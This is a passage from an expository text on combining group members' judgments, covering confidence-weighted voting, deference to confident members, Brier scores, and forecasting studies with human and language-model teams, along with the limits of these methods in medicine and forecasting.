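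Suppose three people estimate a distance of 1,000 kilometres at 950, 700 and 600. Their average is 750. If the person who said 950 is the most confident and the others move halfway towards 950, the average becomes 850. If the person who said 600 is the most confident and the others move halfway towards 600, it becomes 675. Discussion can therefore reduce or increase the error from the same private estimates, depending on who is most confident.

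Silver and colleagues explain their finding by arguing that groups typically listen to their most confident members. If so, slating should predict such groups fairly well, whether they improve or get worse. It would also improve on averaging in the same groups, so the finding is not evidence that discussion adds anything beyond deference to confident members. The finding is easier to use for explaining past results than for predicting new ones, because unless the members have a record on similar questions, a researcher can measure whether the confident ones were accurate only after learning the correct answers.

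### Forecasting teams

Forecasters often state probabilities, which are easy to combine, but team forecasting does not always produce a joint answer. Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe a tournament on world events in which working in teams improved forecasters' calibration and their ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that would not. Barbara Mellers told Pharmacy Times that team members could share information and discuss their reasons but still submitted anonymous forecasts. Statistical algorithms then combined the individual forecasts. The tournament is therefore evidence of how discussion affects private forecasts, but it provides no team forecast to compare with a formula.

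Such studies usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The blog Entropic Thoughts summarises a 2021 analysis by Satopää, Mellers, Tetlock and a colleague, in which forecasters with training scored 0.19 and those in teams 0.14. About 0.03 of that improvement came from less noise, and 0.01 each from better information and less bias. Averaging independent forecasts also reduces noise, so it might have produced much of the teams' gain without any discussion.

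Recent studies of live discussion rarely compare a group's forecast with a pool of its members' own forecasts. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) reports sports forecasts by small human teams, with and without AI agents taking part in their meetings. The teams beat the accuracy implied by Las Vegas odds on questions about two competing sports teams, but fell short of it on over/under questions, which ask whether a total will exceed a set number. Betting odds are a demanding standard, but this comparison doesn't show whether the teams did better than a pool of their members' own forecasts. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues cite a 2022 study as a replication of the Buenos Aires result, with small groups predicting the future better than individuals and crowds.

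The closest comparison from 2026 used language models instead of people. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), teams of three different models forecast the winners of 12 groups and 32 knockout matches at the football World Cup. Each model first gave a team and a probability alone, then the three exchanged short messages until they agreed on both. The consensus forecasts had lower Brier scores than the average of the private ones. In two of the study's other tasks, teams of copies of one model gained nothing from talking. The result shows that a discussed forecast can beat a plain average, but not how often this happens in human teams, because language models may change their answers for different reasons than people do.

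### Panels judging a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate between two AI systems about a scientific claim and decided which side was right. Some then discussed it in chatrooms of two to four people. Their accuracy went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. The researchers also formed 72 artificial trios from people who had read the same debate. A majority vote of their private verdicts was right in 62.5% of trios, and a confidence-weighted vote in 65.3%, a difference of two trios. These figures do not compare each chatroom group with a simulated vote of its own members, because the trios included people from other experiments and the chatroom participants gave individual answers instead of a joint verdict.

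### What changes outside the laboratory

When two people disagree on a question with two options, one of them must be right. With 20 possible diagnoses, two students can disagree and both be wrong, and slating then gives a wrong answer whichever student it follows.

A single confidence rating also contains less information when there are more options. A student who is 60% sure of one of two answers must be 40% sure of the other, but a student who is 40% sure of pneumonia might divide the remaining 60% evenly among 19 other conditions or put most of it on one. The two-option version of CWMV fails here because the log odds of 40% are negative, so the student's vote for pneumonia would count against it.

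The same multiplication works if every member gives a probability for every diagnosis. Suppose all 20 diagnoses are equally likely at the start, two students are 40% sure of pneumonia, and a third is 60% sure of a blocked artery in the lung. If each student spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other diagnoses, multiplying the three probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling the products makes pneumonia 78% likely. If the first two students had each put 35% on the blocked artery as their second choice, the blocked artery would be 96% likely. A researcher who collected only first choices and confidence ratings, as Hautz and colleagues did, could not tell which answer the optimal rule gives, because both are identical in the two cases.

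For a quantity such as a height or a price, the formula requires a measure of how far off each estimate could be. For example, two people with independent, unbiased errors might estimate 300 metres with a typical error of 50 and 500 metres with a typical error of 150. The best combination weights each estimate by one over its squared typical error, like the optimal rule for the contrast task. The first estimate counts nine times as much as the second, and the result is 320 metres. If the two had instead given confidence ratings of 8 and 6 out of 10, weighting by those would give 386 metres. A weighted average of this kind cannot fall outside the range of the private estimates, but Navajas and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups did agree on answers outside it.

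Confidence scales differ from study to study. The Berlin students rated their confidence from 1 to 10, the Buenos Aires audience from 0 to 10, and the debate judges from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100. On the judges' scale, a person guessing between two answers might reasonably choose 0 or 50, so the ratings are not the probabilities that CWMV needs.

Members of professional groups have also often learned from the same sources, and CWMV counts this shared information once per member. Suppose five forecasters have all read the same opinion poll and each gives an event a 60% chance. CWMV combines their forecasts into 88%. If events like this happen 60% of the time, forecasts of 60% have an average Brier score of 0.24, while forecasts of 88% have one of 0.32, which is worse than always saying 50%. Forecasters who discussed the question would probably notice they had all read the same poll.

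Doctors have similar training but may know different facts about a patient, as in a hidden profile. Hautz and colleagues note as a limitation that both members of each pair saw the same information, which may not happen in a hospital. The 11-point advantage over slating could be larger on a ward if colleagues exchange what each has noticed, or smaller if they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

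Feedback is also slower than in most of the contrast experiments, where partners learned the right answer after each trial. A doctor may learn weeks later that a diagnosis was wrong, or never learn it if the patient recovers anyway. Forecasts about world events can take months to resolve. Without a record of who was right, members have little basis for weighing a colleague's judgment except how confident the colleague sounds.

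Missing feedback also makes it hard for a researcher to set the weights. If a doctor has given 50 diagnoses at 80% confidence and 40 were right, the doctor's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, and the log-odds weight anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3. The Berlin students each diagnosed six patients, so their weights would be even less certain.
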